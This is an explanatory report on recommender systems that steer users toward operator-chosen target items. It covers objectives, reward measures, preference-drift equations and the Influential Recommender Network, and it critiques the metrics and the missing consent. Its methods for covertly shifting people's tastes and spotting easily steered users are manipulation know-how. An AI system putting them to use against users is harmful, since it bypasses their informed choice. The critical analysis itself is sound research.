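# Recommender systems that steer users toward chosen items: objectives, methods and misuse

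## What a steering recommender is and how it differs from an ordinary one

A recommender system is software that helps people find items they may like in a collection too large to browse, such as a film catalogue, a shop or a feed of short videos. An ordinary recommender estimates how likely a person is to accept each item and puts the most likely ones at the top. With a steering recommender, the operator chooses an item in advance, and the software picks a series of recommendations meant to make the user want that item. Researchers mostly call such systems "influential" or "proactive". The chosen item is the target, and the series of recommendations leading up to it is the path.

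Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Influential Recommender System*, explain the idea with an invented film viewer, Eric. He has watched *Inception* and then *The Matrix*, and the operator wants him to watch *The Notebook*, a classic romance. Recommending it now would probably fail. But another viewer, Tom, also watched *The Matrix* and went on to *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, so Eric may well do the same. Zhu and colleagues count *Avatar* as a romance, and its director, James Cameron, also made *Titanic*, so *Titanic* comes next. A third viewer, Jenny, likes romances, and her history leads on to *The Notebook*. By then Eric has accepted four films in a row, each similar to the one before, and *The Notebook* looks like any other suggestion.

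### Histories, embeddings and rewards

A recommender works from an interaction history, the time-ordered list of items a user has watched, clicked or bought. The survey *Sequence-Aware Recommender Systems* (2018) pointed out that many older algorithms ignored the order, although operators' logs often contain it. Steering depends on this order. The basic tool is next-item prediction, in which a model uses the items so far to assign every item in the catalogue a probability of coming next. This closely resembles predicting the next word of a sentence, so Zhu and colleagues build their system on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

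Researchers then assume that the result is an acceptance probability, the chance that the user would take up the item if the system showed it. *CSRec* (2024) objects that a recommender controls what people see, so each recommendation intervenes in a decision, and a model of past preferences need not describe how someone responds to that intervention.

To compare people with items, the model turns both into embeddings, lists of numbers that act as coordinates. Zhu and colleagues' best settings used 30 numbers per item for films and 40 for music. In a simplified example with two numbers, the first stands for science fiction and the second for romance, and Eric is at (0.9, 0.1). A common measure of fit is the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. A pure space adventure at (1, 0) scores 0.9 with Eric, *Avatar* at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.78, and *The Notebook*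 at (0, 1) scores 0.1, so an ordinary recommender shows him the space adventure.

*Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates users whose tastes shift with every item they accept. A user's new embedding is 80 percent old embedding and 20 percent accepted item. If Eric accepts the space adventure, the better match for his present taste, he moves to (0.92, 0.08), and his score for the target, *The Notebook*, falls to 0.08. If he accepts *Avatar*, a slightly worse match, he moves to (0.88, 0.20), and the score doubles to 0.20. When recommendations change what a user likes in this way, the change is called preference drift. Bi and colleagues chose the 80/20 rule for their simulation and did not measure it in people.

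A single step is easy to score, but a path is harder because a film that helps only three steps later looks like a mediocre pick when it is recommended. Reinforcement learning handles such problems by having a program act, receive a number after each action, and adjust itself to increase the total over a whole series of actions. *Tunable LLM-based Proactive Recommendation Agent* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms for this task. The state is the user's history so far, and an action is the recommendation of one item. The reward is the number received after the action, and the policy is the rule for choosing what to recommend, given the history and the target. For Eric, the first state consists of *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the first action is to recommend *The Abyss*. If he accepts, the next state contains all three films.

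During training, a user simulator usually supplies Eric's reactions. The simulator is often an ordinary next-item model trained on old logs. Not every steering recommender learns by reinforcement. Zhu and colleagues' system imitates histories that happen to end at a given item, and Bi and colleagues re-rank the output of an existing recommender. In those cases, "reward" loosely means whatever makes the software favour movement toward the target.

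### The objective makes the difference

*ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent formal definition. The system takes a user's history and a target, which the platform chooses from items new to the user, and returns a path of limited length. The user should be likely to accept every item on the path, and the path as a whole should raise the probability that the user eventually accepts the target. Without the second requirement, the system would be an ordinary recommender.

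A recommender that only predicts what a user will choose next almost never leads the user to a chosen target. Zhu and colleagues had six ordinary recommenders produce up to 20 recommendations in a row for each user in a film data set, with a randomly drawn film as the target. None of the six reached it for more than 0.6 percent of users. The researchers then kept the same models and changed only the selection rule, so that each step recommended whichever of the model's 50 best candidates was closest to the target. The success rate rose to between 1.2 and 7.3 percent, depending on the model. That is still low, and it assumes that users accept whatever the system shows them.

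The length of the candidate list controls how far the system can depart from ordinary recommendations. With a single candidate, the model is an ordinary recommender. If the list contains the entire catalogue, the closest item to the target is the target itself, and the system may show it at once. Steering happens between these extremes, and Zhu and colleagues found no length that was best for both reaching the target and keeping the path smooth.

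The target can be something other than a single film. Bi and colleagues allow it to be a topic, and Chen, Peng and colleagues, in *ProRec-Video*, target a whole area of interest, such as sport, on short-video platforms. The target can also be an opinion.

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* that research mostly leaves open who chooses the target. In their own system, the operator decides the purpose of the steering and the software chooses the individual targets. One component generates a target, which is a point in the embedding space that stands for a little-known item, and learns from a score that combines user feedback with the obscurity of the recommended items. A second component then picks recommendations that bring the user closer to that point.

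### Boundaries with neighbouring ideas

Advertising often has the same purpose as a steering recommender, but an advertisement shows the target item immediately, to someone who may have no interest in it. Zhu and colleagues call this "hard-selling". Hou and colleagues add that users often ignore unfamiliar items that a platform pushes straight into the feed. A steering recommender first builds the user's interest through intermediate items, which look like normal suggestions because each one, taken alone, is roughly that.

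A system that only maximises clicks can also change people. Bi and colleagues describe a loop in which the recommender caters to an interest, the user's clicks confirm it, and the next round caters to it more. Such a system might even learn to shift users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. But it is not a steering recommender, because nobody chose beforehand where users should end up. Systems that only diversify recommendations are excluded for the same reason. In *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks*, Pan, Bi and colleagues (2024) distinguish steering toward a target item from steering without one, where the system shows people varied material to broaden their interests. This report uses "steering recommender" only for systems that steer toward a target item.

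Outsiders can also manipulate recommendations, for instance by planting fake accounts and ratings so that an ordinary recommender promotes their product. The operator is a victim of such an attack, whereas in a steering recommender the operator sets the objective and the data can be genuine.

A steering recommender chooses a list of items for a given person, whereas "influence maximisation", a term from network science, refers to choosing which people to target. *Identifying Influential Users in Unknown Social Networks for Adaptive Incentive Allocation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the problem of selecting a number of users in a social network so that influence spreads as widely as possible. *Adaptive discount allocation in social networks* (Yuan and Tang, 2017) studies a marketing version, in which the problem is to decide which customers should get a discount at the start,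 and how large it should be, so that the most people adopt the product.

Pan and colleagues' system falls on both sides of this distinction. It is steering by the definition above, with a target item and target users, but it reaches those users through their friends. It recommends the item to friends who are likely to enjoy it, so that their interest might spread to the target users. Since the item may displace something the friends would have liked more, the system is also designed to limit the harm to their own recommendations.

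"Steerable" means that users steer the recommender, rather than the reverse. *CLEAR* (2026) uses the word for a recommender that people can steer through an editable, plain-language record of each user's interests.

### Where the idea came from

The phrase "proactive recommendation" is older than the Eric example. Wu, Bai and Kang (2019), in *Adaptive incentive allocation for influence-aware proactive recommendation*, proposed it for systems that use incentives and social influence to meet "system-level objectives" while keeping users satisfied. In the 2021 follow-up, Wu and colleagues give the example of commuting. An ordinary recommender cannot persuade drivers to take the bus, so the provider offers rewards from a limited budget and favours people whose behaviour others tend to copy. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Intelligent and effective incentivization strategies towards proactive recommendations*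 (2022), includes earlier work on commuting from 2018.

In the 2021 model, each person has a fixed preference for every option, a number between 0 and 1, and the incentive must help outweigh it. If the incentive is removed, the person's choice again depends only on that preference and on friends' influence. Zhu and colleagues offer no incentive and instead try to change the preference itself.

They also say they were the first to bring proactivity and influence to recommender systems, and Wang and colleagues (2025) credit them with the concept. The claim is fair if it means leading an individual along a path of items, but too broad if it covers every recommender that serves the operator's goals as well as the user's. Related ideas also existed outside the field. Bi and colleagues point to earlier dialogue systems that lead a conversation toward a set topic, and Zhu and colleagues point to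 Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about how much information a sender should disclose to influence a receiver.

Research on steering recommenders has grown quickly since 2024, when Bi and colleagues published their re-ranking method and Pan and colleagues published their method of steering a user indirectly, through friends. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used a large language model to plan the path. A language-model agent that revises its plan after each user response followed in 2025. The short-video system, from researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology and Academy of Military Science, appeared in 2026, followed by Xia and colleagues' fairness work and Hou and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The group of researchers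 is still fairly small, and two of them, Wenjie Wang and Fuli Feng, co-wrote both language-model papers, the re-ranking paper and the paper on steering through friends.

### What the builders want it for

One of the two main reasons researchers give for building such systems is commercial. Zhu and colleagues write that a business may want customers to notice promotional items or new arrivals that fall outside their interests, which an ordinary recommender will not show them. Hou and colleagues give two examples in which the need for steering comes from the operator's stock. In one, a streaming service has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue, and in the other, an online shop has a new line of tech accessories.

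The other reason is the filter bubble, the idea that a system which keeps serving people's existing tastes narrows what they see and may polarise opinion. Bi and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all present steering as a way to help users out of the bubble. Whether a named target is the right remedy is debatable, because a system can broaden people's tastes without one. Xia and colleagues have a third purpose, which is closer to the commercial one but serves small suppliers. They want little-known items, and their creators and sellers, to get a fairer share of attention.

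The software works the same way whatever the reason for choosing a target, because the target is just an input. The reason mostly plays no part in the experiments either. Zhu and colleagues drew their targets at random to avoid the bias of picking by hand, and Bi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues (2025) also used random targets. A film drawn at random isn't a new product that someone is trying to promote, and nobody has checked whether it would benefit the viewer.

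## How moving a user is turned into a reward

Researchers who build a steering recommender need to measure how far a path of recommended items has moved a user. The user's history is usually written as S, and the maximum number of items in a path as L. Zhu and colleagues set L to 20 and end the path early if the target item appears, while Hou and colleagues set L to 10.

Researchers can't directly observe how much Eric wants to see *The Notebook*, so they use the user simulator's acceptance probability, written P(item | S), where S is the user's history. They query the simulator once with S alone and once with the path added to S, as if Eric had watched everything on it. They count the difference between the two probabilities as movement, although it measures a change in the simulator's prediction, not in Eric himself.

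### Interest gain, rank gain and success rate

The most common measure is the interest gain, which papers call "increase of interest" or IoI:

interest gain = log P(target | S + path) − log P(target | S)

Researchers average this difference of logarithms over all test users. The difference equals the logarithm of the factor by which the probability grew. Zhu and colleagues' system scored 2.61 on MovieLens-1M, a widely used set of film ratings, so the probability typically grew about 13.6 times. But in a catalogue of 3,415 films, a film with an average share of the probability starts at about 0.03 percent, and would rise only to 0.4 percent, or one chance in 250. A rise from 0.001 to 0.0136 percent also gets the same score as a rise from 5 to 68 percent, although only the second would make the user likely to watch the film.

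The rank gain (IoR) is the number of places the target climbs in the simulator's ranking. The same system raised the target 805 places on average. A film that climbs from place 1,500 to place 695 is still invisible to someone who only sees the top 20. A large rank gain can also come with a very small interest gain. When Zhu and colleagues tried a simple method that finds the shortest chain of films between the user's last film and the target, the target rose 363 places, but the interest gain was only 0.009, less than a 1 percent increase in probability. This is probably because hundreds of films far down the ranking have almost the same tiny probability, so a very small increase moves one past many others.

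The success rate is the share of recommended paths that contain the target within a set number of steps. For Zhu and colleagues' system, it was 25.9 percent within 20 steps. It doesn't measure whether the user came to want the target, and it is easy to inflate. In their 2024 paper on planning paths with language models, Wang and colleagues took the paths from Zhu and colleagues' method and added the target to the end of every path that lacked it. The success rate rose from 26.8 to 100 percent, but the interest gain stayed at 2.68.

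### Acceptance and smoothness

A path works only if the user keeps accepting the items on it. Hou and colleagues therefore measure mean acceptance, which is the probability that the user accepts each item, given S and the items before it, averaged over the path. They call this "click-through rate", although they calculate it from embeddings and not from observed clicks. They take the inner product of the user's and the item's embeddings and use a sigmoid function to convert it to a value between 0 and 1. An inner product of zero, which normally means that the user and item have nothing in common, becomes 0.5, so a mean acceptance of 0.5 is not evidence that users would accept half of the items.

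Zhu and colleagues measure a path's smoothness by its perplexity, a measure from language modelling that is the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability of the items on the path. If every film on a path had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100, as though the user were choosing at random among 100 equally likely films. Lower values mean a smoother path. The paper reports logarithms, which convert to a perplexity of about 140 for its steering system and 44 for the most predictable ordinary recommender. (The last line of the printed formula omits the minus sign and the division by path length, but the reported values fit the standard definition.) The path with the lowest perplexity is the most predictable one according to the simulator, but a viewer might enjoy another path more.

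Different measures of acceptance can rank the same methods in opposite order. Wang and colleagues measured acceptance by the average rank of a path's items in a conventional simulator's list, and by a score between 0 and 1 from language models that played the user. On a music data set, all five language models gave higher scores to the paths that a GPT model had planned with its most elaborate prompt than to those from Zhu and colleagues' older method. The conventional simulator ranked the artists on the GPT paths much lower, at place 3,824 on average, compared with 1,255 for the older method.

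### One name for different measures

Bi and colleagues also report an "increase of interest", but they compute it as the inner product of the user's and the target's embeddings after the path minus the inner product before it. Both embeddings have length one, so no inner product can exceed 1. Their best result was 0.265 after 20 rounds. A difference of 0.265 in log probability would be a modest 30 percent rise in probability, but on their scale it is about a quarter of the distance between no match and a perfect match.

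Zhu and colleagues' method therefore has an "increase of interest" of 2.61 in the original paper and 0.065 in Bi and colleagues' comparison. Hou and colleagues, who use the logarithmic formula, report 1.73 for it, with a different simulator and differently prepared data. The simulator alone can make a large difference. Hou and colleagues report a rank gain of 443 places for the method under one simulator and 76 under another. Because of these differences, scores are comparable only within a single experiment. This also applies to "coherence", the similarity of neighbouring items on a path, which Wang and colleagues measure by comparing text embeddings and Hou and colleagues by counting how often two neighbours share at least one feature, such as a genre.

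### How an accepted item changes the user

The logarithmic interest gain needs no theory of how tastes change, because the simulator just reads a longer history. Bi and colleagues' simulation does need one, and they use the most common equation for preference drift:

new user vector = γ × old user vector + (1 − γ) × item vector

This is the 80/20 rule from Eric's example, with γ set to 0.8. Taste becomes a weighted average in which older influences fade. After three accepted items, about half of the original vector is left, and after ten, about 11 percent.

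Bi and colleagues add two boredom effects. If at least five of the last ten accepted items belong to one category, the simulation shrinks that part of the user's vector by 20 percent and rescales the whole vector to length one. Each earlier interaction with an item also takes 0.1 off the match between that item and the user. The user is more likely than not to accept an item only if the match exceeds 0.8. Since a perfect match is 1, after two interactions the user has at most an even chance of accepting the item again.

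The drift equation assumes a psychological effect that Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, identify as mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. The effect is well supported, but much of the evidence comes from meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't know Japanese. In one of the more relevant experiments, people looked at pictures of invented products, and their ratings of attractiveness rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each extra exposure. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points. A film takes two hours to watch and people have opinions about it afterwards, but the equation leaves those opinions out, so in the model someone who accepts a film and hates it moves toward it just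 as far as someone who loves it.

Curmei and colleagues also describe two alternatives. In their model of operant conditioning, in which rewards and punishments shape behaviour, users compare each item with what earlier ones led them to expect, then move toward it if it is better and away if it is worse. With hedonic adaptation, users drift back to a fixed personal baseline, whatever the system shows them. In one study, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute.

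Adaptation would limit how far recommendations can steer a user. Suppose each recommendation moves a user a tenth of the way toward the same item, and adaptation moves the user a tenth of the way back to the baseline. Under Curmei and colleagues' equations, a user who starts at the baseline never gets more than halfway to the item. The movement would also fade once the recommendations stopped, and the usual measures would miss this because their second reading comes right at the end of the path. Curmei and colleagues did not test their equations on data from a working recommender and do not claim that the equations would fit such data well.

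Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people are drawn toward content they already like and repelled by content they dislike, which psychologists call biased assimilation:

new user vector = old user vector + η × (match between user and item) × item vector

They then rescale the result to length one. The step size η controls how fast tastes change, and a negative match pushes the user away from the item. Dean and Morgenstern prove that showing the same item repeatedly draws users to it if they liked it at the start, and drives them to its exact opposite if they disliked it.

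The reason steering needs a path depends on the equation. Under Bi and colleagues' equation, no accepted item moves a user closer to the target than the target itself does, so intermediate items help only because the user is more likely to accept them. Under biased assimilation, they may be necessary even for a user who accepts every recommendation. Suppose Eric dislikes romance, his coordinates for science fiction and romance are (0.90, −0.44), and the step size is 0.5. Watching *The Notebook*, at (0, 1), lowers his romance coordinate to −0.59. If he instead watches a film with *Avatar*'s mix of (0.8, 0.6), which he likes on balance, the coordinate rises to −0.27. After three such films it is 0.12, and watching *The Notebook* would then raise it further. This is a good argument for gradual paths, but Dean and Morgenstern, like Bi and colleagues, assume their equation and do not measure it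 in people.

### The conflict between movement and acceptance

The items that move a user furthest tend to be the ones the user is least likely to accept. In Bi and colleagues' simulation, users accepted 55.6 percent of an ordinary recommender's suggestions, but their interest in the target did not rise. Bi and colleagues' method raised interest by 0.265, but acceptance fell to 40.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues' method raised interest by 0.065, with acceptance at 50.3 percent.

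A designer can combine the two aims in a weighted sum, acceptance + λ × movement, where λ sets how much movement counts, or in a product, acceptance × movement. Eric's original coordinates of (0.9, 0.1) show the difference if we treat his match with each film as the probability that he accepts it, and measure movement as the change in his match with *The Notebook* under the 80/20 rule.

| Film | Acceptance | Movement | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 2 | Sum, λ = 10 | Product |
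|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space adventure | 0.90 | −0.02 | **0.89** | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.018 |
| *Avatar* | 0.78 | +0.10 | 0.83 | **0.98** | 1.78 | **0.078** |
| *The Notebook* | 0.10 | +0.18 | 0.19 | 0.46 | **1.90** | 0.018 |

With a small λ, the sum picks the same film as an ordinary recommender, and with a large λ, it shows Eric the target immediately. The operator can set λ anywhere in between to control how hard the system pushes. The product has no such weight. If users move only when they accept an item, the product equals the expected movement from showing that item. Bi and colleagues chose multiplication to keep items with little chance of acceptance from getting high scores.

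Their product beat a weighted sum on both acceptance and interest gain, where the sum reached 37.7 percent and 0.208. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying instead of adding, because the sum rewarded items for being similar to the target, whereas the product rewarded them for the change they would cause in the user. Bi and colleagues attribute the sum's weaker result to the similarity term.

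The parts of a sum also need to be on a common scale, or a rank gain in the hundreds would outweigh an acceptance probability below 1. Hou and colleagues adjust interest gain, rank gain and mean acceptance for their average size and spread, then add them with equal weight. Xia and colleagues add user feedback to a weighted reward for movement. As that weight rose to 0.1, recommendations suited users better and the system treated little-known items more fairly, but both results worsened at higher weights.

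The strength of the conflict between interest gain and acceptance depends on the data and the starting model. Hou and colleagues first trained their model to imitate existing histories and then trained it on the reward. For video games, training on the reward raised interest gain from 0.42 to 1.12 but lowered mean acceptance from 0.75 to 0.56. For books, it raised both, interest gain from 0.17 to 2.98 and acceptance from 0.64 to 0.86. The first-stage model for books had low interest gain and only moderate acceptance, so it had room to improve on both.

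### Rewards at the end or at every step

The interest gain compares the start of a path with its end, so the simplest approach is to give the whole reward once the path is complete. The learning program then has to work out which items contributed to it. Alternatively, the program can receive a reward after each item, equal to the change in interest since the previous item. Hou and colleagues show that any reward for a whole path can be split this way into smaller rewards that add up to the original total.

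Suppose that the log probability of the target starts at −8.0 and goes to −7.5, −7.7 and −6.0 over three recommendations. The step rewards are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.7, and they add up to 2.0, the interest gain of the whole path. A program that maximises the total will accept the small loss at the second step, whereas one that picks the best immediate step might avoid the second item and never find the third. Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, so the rewards no longer add up to the interest gain, and early progress counts for more than late progress. Since the average step brings a small gain, summed rewards can also favour longer paths even when they are worse.

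Xia and colleagues use both kinds of timing. The component that picks items receives a reward at every step for reducing the distance between the user's vector and the target. The component that sets targets receives a reward totaled over several steps. The system worked best when it set a new target every three steps.

### Who chooses the target

The papers describe the target as the platform's choice, but in their main experiments both Hou and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues draw it at random. They also exclude some of the items that operators would most want to promote. Zhu and colleagues only allow targets with at least five recorded interactions, and Hou and colleagues remove rarely used items from their data. New items have no interactions, so the experiments don't cover cases like the streaming service's new jazz catalogue.

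How hard a random target is to reach also depends on the user. To check whether this matters, Hou and colleagues ranked possible targets by each user's apparent willingness to accept them and chose some at the 20th, 40th and 60th percentiles, where higher percentiles mean less interest. Their method still did better than the alternatives they tested. This shows that it can handle reluctant users in simulation, but the experiment could not check whether the reluctance was justified.

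None of these formulas contains a term for whether the user ends up better off or would have agreed to be moved. Acceptance comes closest, but it concerns one item at a time. Eric might happily watch every film on the path and still object if he learned that someone had planned where it would lead. Hou and colleagues acknowledge in a closing statement that such systems should be aligned with "user utility and ethical standards", but their reward includes only interest gain, rank gain and acceptance.

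Adding other familiar measures would not necessarily help. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that pushes users in whatever direction their tastes are already moving. When tastes were fixed, it did worse than a standard recommender. When tastes followed the mere-exposure equation, it did better on both engagement and variety because it changed what users liked, as it was designed to do.

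Dean and Morgenstern propose a reward with the opposite aim. It measures how closely a user's present vector matches the one at the start. The system keeps this match high by drawing items at random with carefully chosen probabilities. With suitable items, the same technique can move a user's tastes to almost any chosen point, and preserving them is the special case where that point is the starting one. This reward doesn't depend on the user's wishes either. If Eric wanted to develop a taste for romances, the reward would fall as he succeeded.

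## Learning paths from other users' histories

The earliest methods for choosing a path use the histories of people who already got from one item to another, as Tom and Jenny did in Eric's example, rather than maximising any of these rewards. Zhu and colleagues first tried two simple methods, a graph search and a re-sorting of an ordinary recommender's suggestions, and then built a neural network that learns from the histories directly.

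### Searching a graph

The graph search combines all the histories into one graph, in which each film is a point. A link joins two films if they appear consecutively in at least one user's history. The links have no direction, and all have equal weight. The algorithm starts from the last film in Eric's history and checks the films one link away, then those two links away, and so on until it reaches the target. The chain of films it followed to the target becomes the path.

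The shortest chain can be abrupt. If a single user rated *The Notebook* straight after *The Matrix*, the chain has one link, and Eric gets the romance immediately. The search also ignores everything in his history except the last film. The simulator gave these paths low probabilities, with a perplexity of about 1,060 on MovieLens-1M and about 19,500 on Lastfm, a data set from the music site Last.fm. Giving each of Lastfm's 2,682 artists the same probability would have produced a perplexity of 2,682, so the artists on these paths had far less than an equal share of the probability.

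Zhu and colleagues also tried a spanning tree, which keeps just enough links to connect the items and leaves a single route between any two. This method did worse, and simulated interest in the target fell slightly on both data sets. When all links count the same, many trees are equally good, so the choice of which links to keep is arbitrary.

The graph search's low success rate is hard to understand. A chain that ends at the target should contain the target, yet the success rate within 20 steps was only 6.9 percent on MovieLens and 3.1 percent on Lastfm. MovieLens has nearly a million ratings of 3,415 films, so most pairs of films should be only a few links apart. Zhu and colleagues mention that the search fails when the graph falls into separate pieces, but that is unlikely with such dense data, and they don't explain the low rate.

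Chen and colleagues later got a very different result with short videos. On a data set in which nearly every user had watched nearly every video, the shortest-path method led 56 percent of simulated users to watch the target, compared with 11 to 16 percent for greedy re-sorting and 21 percent for the network. They attributed this to the density of the data. But the target's predicted score didn't rise after the paths, so the graph search led users to the video without increasing their interest in it, as measured by the model that supplied the scores.

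### Re-sorting an ordinary recommender's suggestions

Greedy re-sorting takes an ordinary recommender's 50 best candidates and shows Eric the one closest to the target. After each film, the system adds it to his history and gets a new list from the recommender.

How Zhu and colleagues measure closeness depends on the data set. For music, they compare embeddings from item2vec, which gives similar coordinates to items that occur in similar histories. For films, they compare genre labels. Films with the same labels have identical coordinates, so if the target is a pure comedy, every other pure comedy on the list is just as close as the target itself. This may be one reason the method often reaches the right kind of film but seldom the target.

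The best adapted recommender on MovieLens was Caser, which uses a type of neural network more common in image recognition. It reached the target in 7.3 percent of cases. Interest rose by 1.38 with re-sorting, whereas it fell by 0.89 without it, but perplexity also rose from 44 to about 114. Among the other adapted recommenders, only TransRec had a larger interest gain, 1.59, but it reached the target in only 4.2 percent of cases. On Lastfm, the adapted recommender with the largest interest gain, 0.20, was one that lists the most popular artists.

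Zhu and colleagues identify two weaknesses. The method chooses one step at a time, and if all 50 candidates are far from the target, picking the closest hardly helps. If the target is a romance and the user is a devoted action fan, the method might pick an action film with a small romantic subplot, then another like it. The recommender was also trained without any target, so it can't prepare early for one that is hard to reach.

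### The Influential Recommender Network

Zhu and colleagues' Influential Recommender Network takes the target as an input from the start of training. No data set contains users whom a recommender steered to a target, so the researchers make training examples from ordinary histories. They cut each history at random into segments of 20 to 60 films, or 20 to 50 artists, and treat the last item of each segment as the target.

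Suppose a much shorter segment runs *Inception*, *The Matrix*, *The Abyss*, *Avatar*, *Titanic*. During training, the network receives *Inception* and the endpoint, *Titanic*, and has to predict *The Matrix*. It then receives *Inception*, *The Matrix* and the same endpoint, and has to predict *The Abyss*. The network learns what people tended to watch on the way to a given film, even though the viewer never set out to reach *Titanic*. When the operator uses the system, it replaces the endpoint with its own target, and the network produces a path item by item.

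The model takes the target into account through its attention mask. To predict the next item, a Transformer computes a weighted average over the items in the sequence, using weights called "attention". The mask determines which items are included. It usually hides all later items, because otherwise the network could copy the answer instead of predicting it. Zhu and colleagues leave the last item, which is the target, visible to every prediction. They also pad short sequences at the front so that the target is always in the same position.

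Their mask can also give the target extra weight. In the usual form of a Transformer, the calculation is:

share of attention for an item ∝ exp(relevance score + mask weight)

The network learns the relevance scores, and the researchers set the mask weight. For the target, they multiply it by a number that belongs to the individual user, the impressionability factor:

mask weight of the target = impressionability factor × general target weight

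Suppose Eric has watched four films, and those films and the target all have a relevance score of zero. The watched films have no extra weight. If the target has none either, each of the five items gets 20 percent of the attention. If the general weight is 1 and Eric's factor is 1, the target's share rises to 40 percent. It would be 29 percent for a user with a factor of 0.5 and 53 percent for one with a factor of 1.5. The idea is that an adventurous user can take larger steps toward the target, while a cautious one needs recommendations closer to past interests.

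Nobody tells the network how impressionable a user is. Each user has an embedding of ten numbers, the factor is a weighted sum of them, and training adjusts all of these numbers along with the rest of the network. The training signal is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −average of log P(actual next item | earlier items, target, user)

If the network gave a probability of 0.01 to the film the person watched next, the loss for that step is 4.6. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3, and at 1 it is zero. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which the researchers later use to judge smoothness, although they calculate it with a separate model. The loss doesn't include interest gain or rank gain. The network moves toward the target only because knowing where a history ended makes it easier to predict the items before the end.

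### Results on music and film data

Zhu and colleagues wanted timestamped data on items that cost little to try, since few people would buy several products just to develop a taste for another. The filtered Lastfm data cover 896 users with an average of 31 artists each, and MovieLens-1M covers 6,040 users with an average of 164 films. The researchers counted every rating, however low, as acceptance. The simulator was the most accurate of four next-item models, but it included a Lastfm user's real next artist in its top 20 only 5 percent of the time.

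The table compares the network with the shortest-path method and with whichever re-sorted recommender reached the target most often. Perplexity is converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Data and method | Target reached | Interest gain | Rank gain | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lastfm, shortest path | 3.1% | 0.02 | 4 | 19,500 |
| Lastfm, re-sorting (TransRec) | 6.3% | 0.02 | 49 | 870 |
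| Lastfm, network | 14.2% | 0.57 | 161 | 770 |
| MovieLens, shortest path | 6.9% | 0.01 | 363 | 1,060 |
| MovieLens, re-sorting (Caser) | 7.3% | 1.38 | 614 | 114 |
| MovieLens, network | 25.9% | 2.61 | 805 | 140 |

Twenty films picked at random would include the target about 0.6 percent of the time, so 25.9 percent is far better than chance, though roughly three out of four paths never reached the target. The paths were also fairly smooth, and on each data set only one re-sorted recommender produced smoother ones. On Lastfm, the interest gain of 0.57 means the probability of the target typically grew by a factor of 1.8, compared with almost 14 on MovieLens. The music network had much less training data, since 31 artists per user make about one training segment, whereas 164 films make roughly four.

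Zhu and colleagues also tracked the two probabilities along the path. With the network, the simulated chance of accepting the target rose steadily while the chance of accepting each recommended item stayed high. With most re-sorted recommenders, the chance of accepting the target barely changed. The analysis excluded paths that reached the target early, which would have complicated the averages.

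The network also still worked as an ordinary recommender when it was given a target. The researchers withheld the last film in each user's history from training, then tested whether the network would recommend it. The film was in the network's top 20 for 24.2 percent of users, compared with 26.4 percent for the best ordinary model.

### Aggressiveness and impressionability

The general target weight controls how strongly the system steers toward the target, which Zhu and colleagues call aggressiveness. In re-sorting, the length of the candidate list controls aggressiveness. The researchers compared five weights from 0 to 1 with five list lengths from 10 to 50, and the network reached the target more often at every level. The levels aren't really equivalent, since there is no reason to assume that a weight of 0.5 is as aggressive as a list of 30. Varying the limit on path length gives a fairer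 comparison. As the limit rose, the network's success rate kept improving, while re-sorting soon stopped benefiting from the extra steps.

A further experiment tested the parts of the mask separately. With all the extra weights at zero, the network reached the target on MovieLens in 0.9 percent of cases, with a perplexity of about 72. When every user had the same target weight of 1, the success rate was 23.2 percent and perplexity was about 137. Adding the impressionability factor increased the success rate by another 2.7 points and the interest gain from 2.01 to 2.61, with almost no change in perplexity. On Lastfm, the three success rates were 0.2, 11.8 and 14.2 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the target's role in the mask, and personalisation adds a smaller amount. It is unclear from the paper whether the network still had access to the target when the weight was zero.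 The zero-weight results were close to those of an ordinary recommender, which suggests that it didn't. If so, the experiment mainly shows the benefit of knowing the target, not of giving it extra weight.

The learned factors formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution on both data sets. Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that people differ in how they respond to influence and that the mask captures the difference. This is weak evidence, because many learned quantities have a bell-shaped distribution, and nobody compared the factors with a personality test or with users' reactions to unfamiliar recommendations. On Lastfm, the network also had to estimate each person's factor from about one segment.

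The factor might even measure something close to the opposite of openness. Training raises it when knowing the last item of a segment helps to predict the others. If someone watches only horror films, the last film helps a lot to predict the rest, so that person could get a high factor without being adventurous. This matters to anyone using the factor, including an operator looking for people who are easy to steer.

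Chen and colleagues measure openness more directly, by how much the videos in a user's recent history differ from each other. In their simulation, the network led 28 percent of the most open tenth of users to the target, but only 8 percent of the least open tenth. The shortest-path method, which has no impressionability factor, also succeeded more often with the most open tenth (71 percent) than with the least open tenth (30 percent). So openness, measured this way, seems to matter in simulation, but the pattern is not evidence that the network's impressionability factor captures it.

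### Users who say no

All three methods assume that the user accepts every recommendation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave reactions to individual items for future work. This is a strong assumption for a path of 20 items. If a user accepted each item independently with a probability of 90 percent, the chance of accepting all 20 would be about 12 percent. At 50 percent, it would be about one in a million.

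An operator could run the network again after each response, using only the items that the user actually accepted. But the network's input cannot represent a refusal. If Eric turns down *The Abyss*, his history and the probabilities for the next recommendation stay the same. Someone would have to add a rule to remove rejected films, and the network would still learn nothing from the refusal about what else he might dislike.

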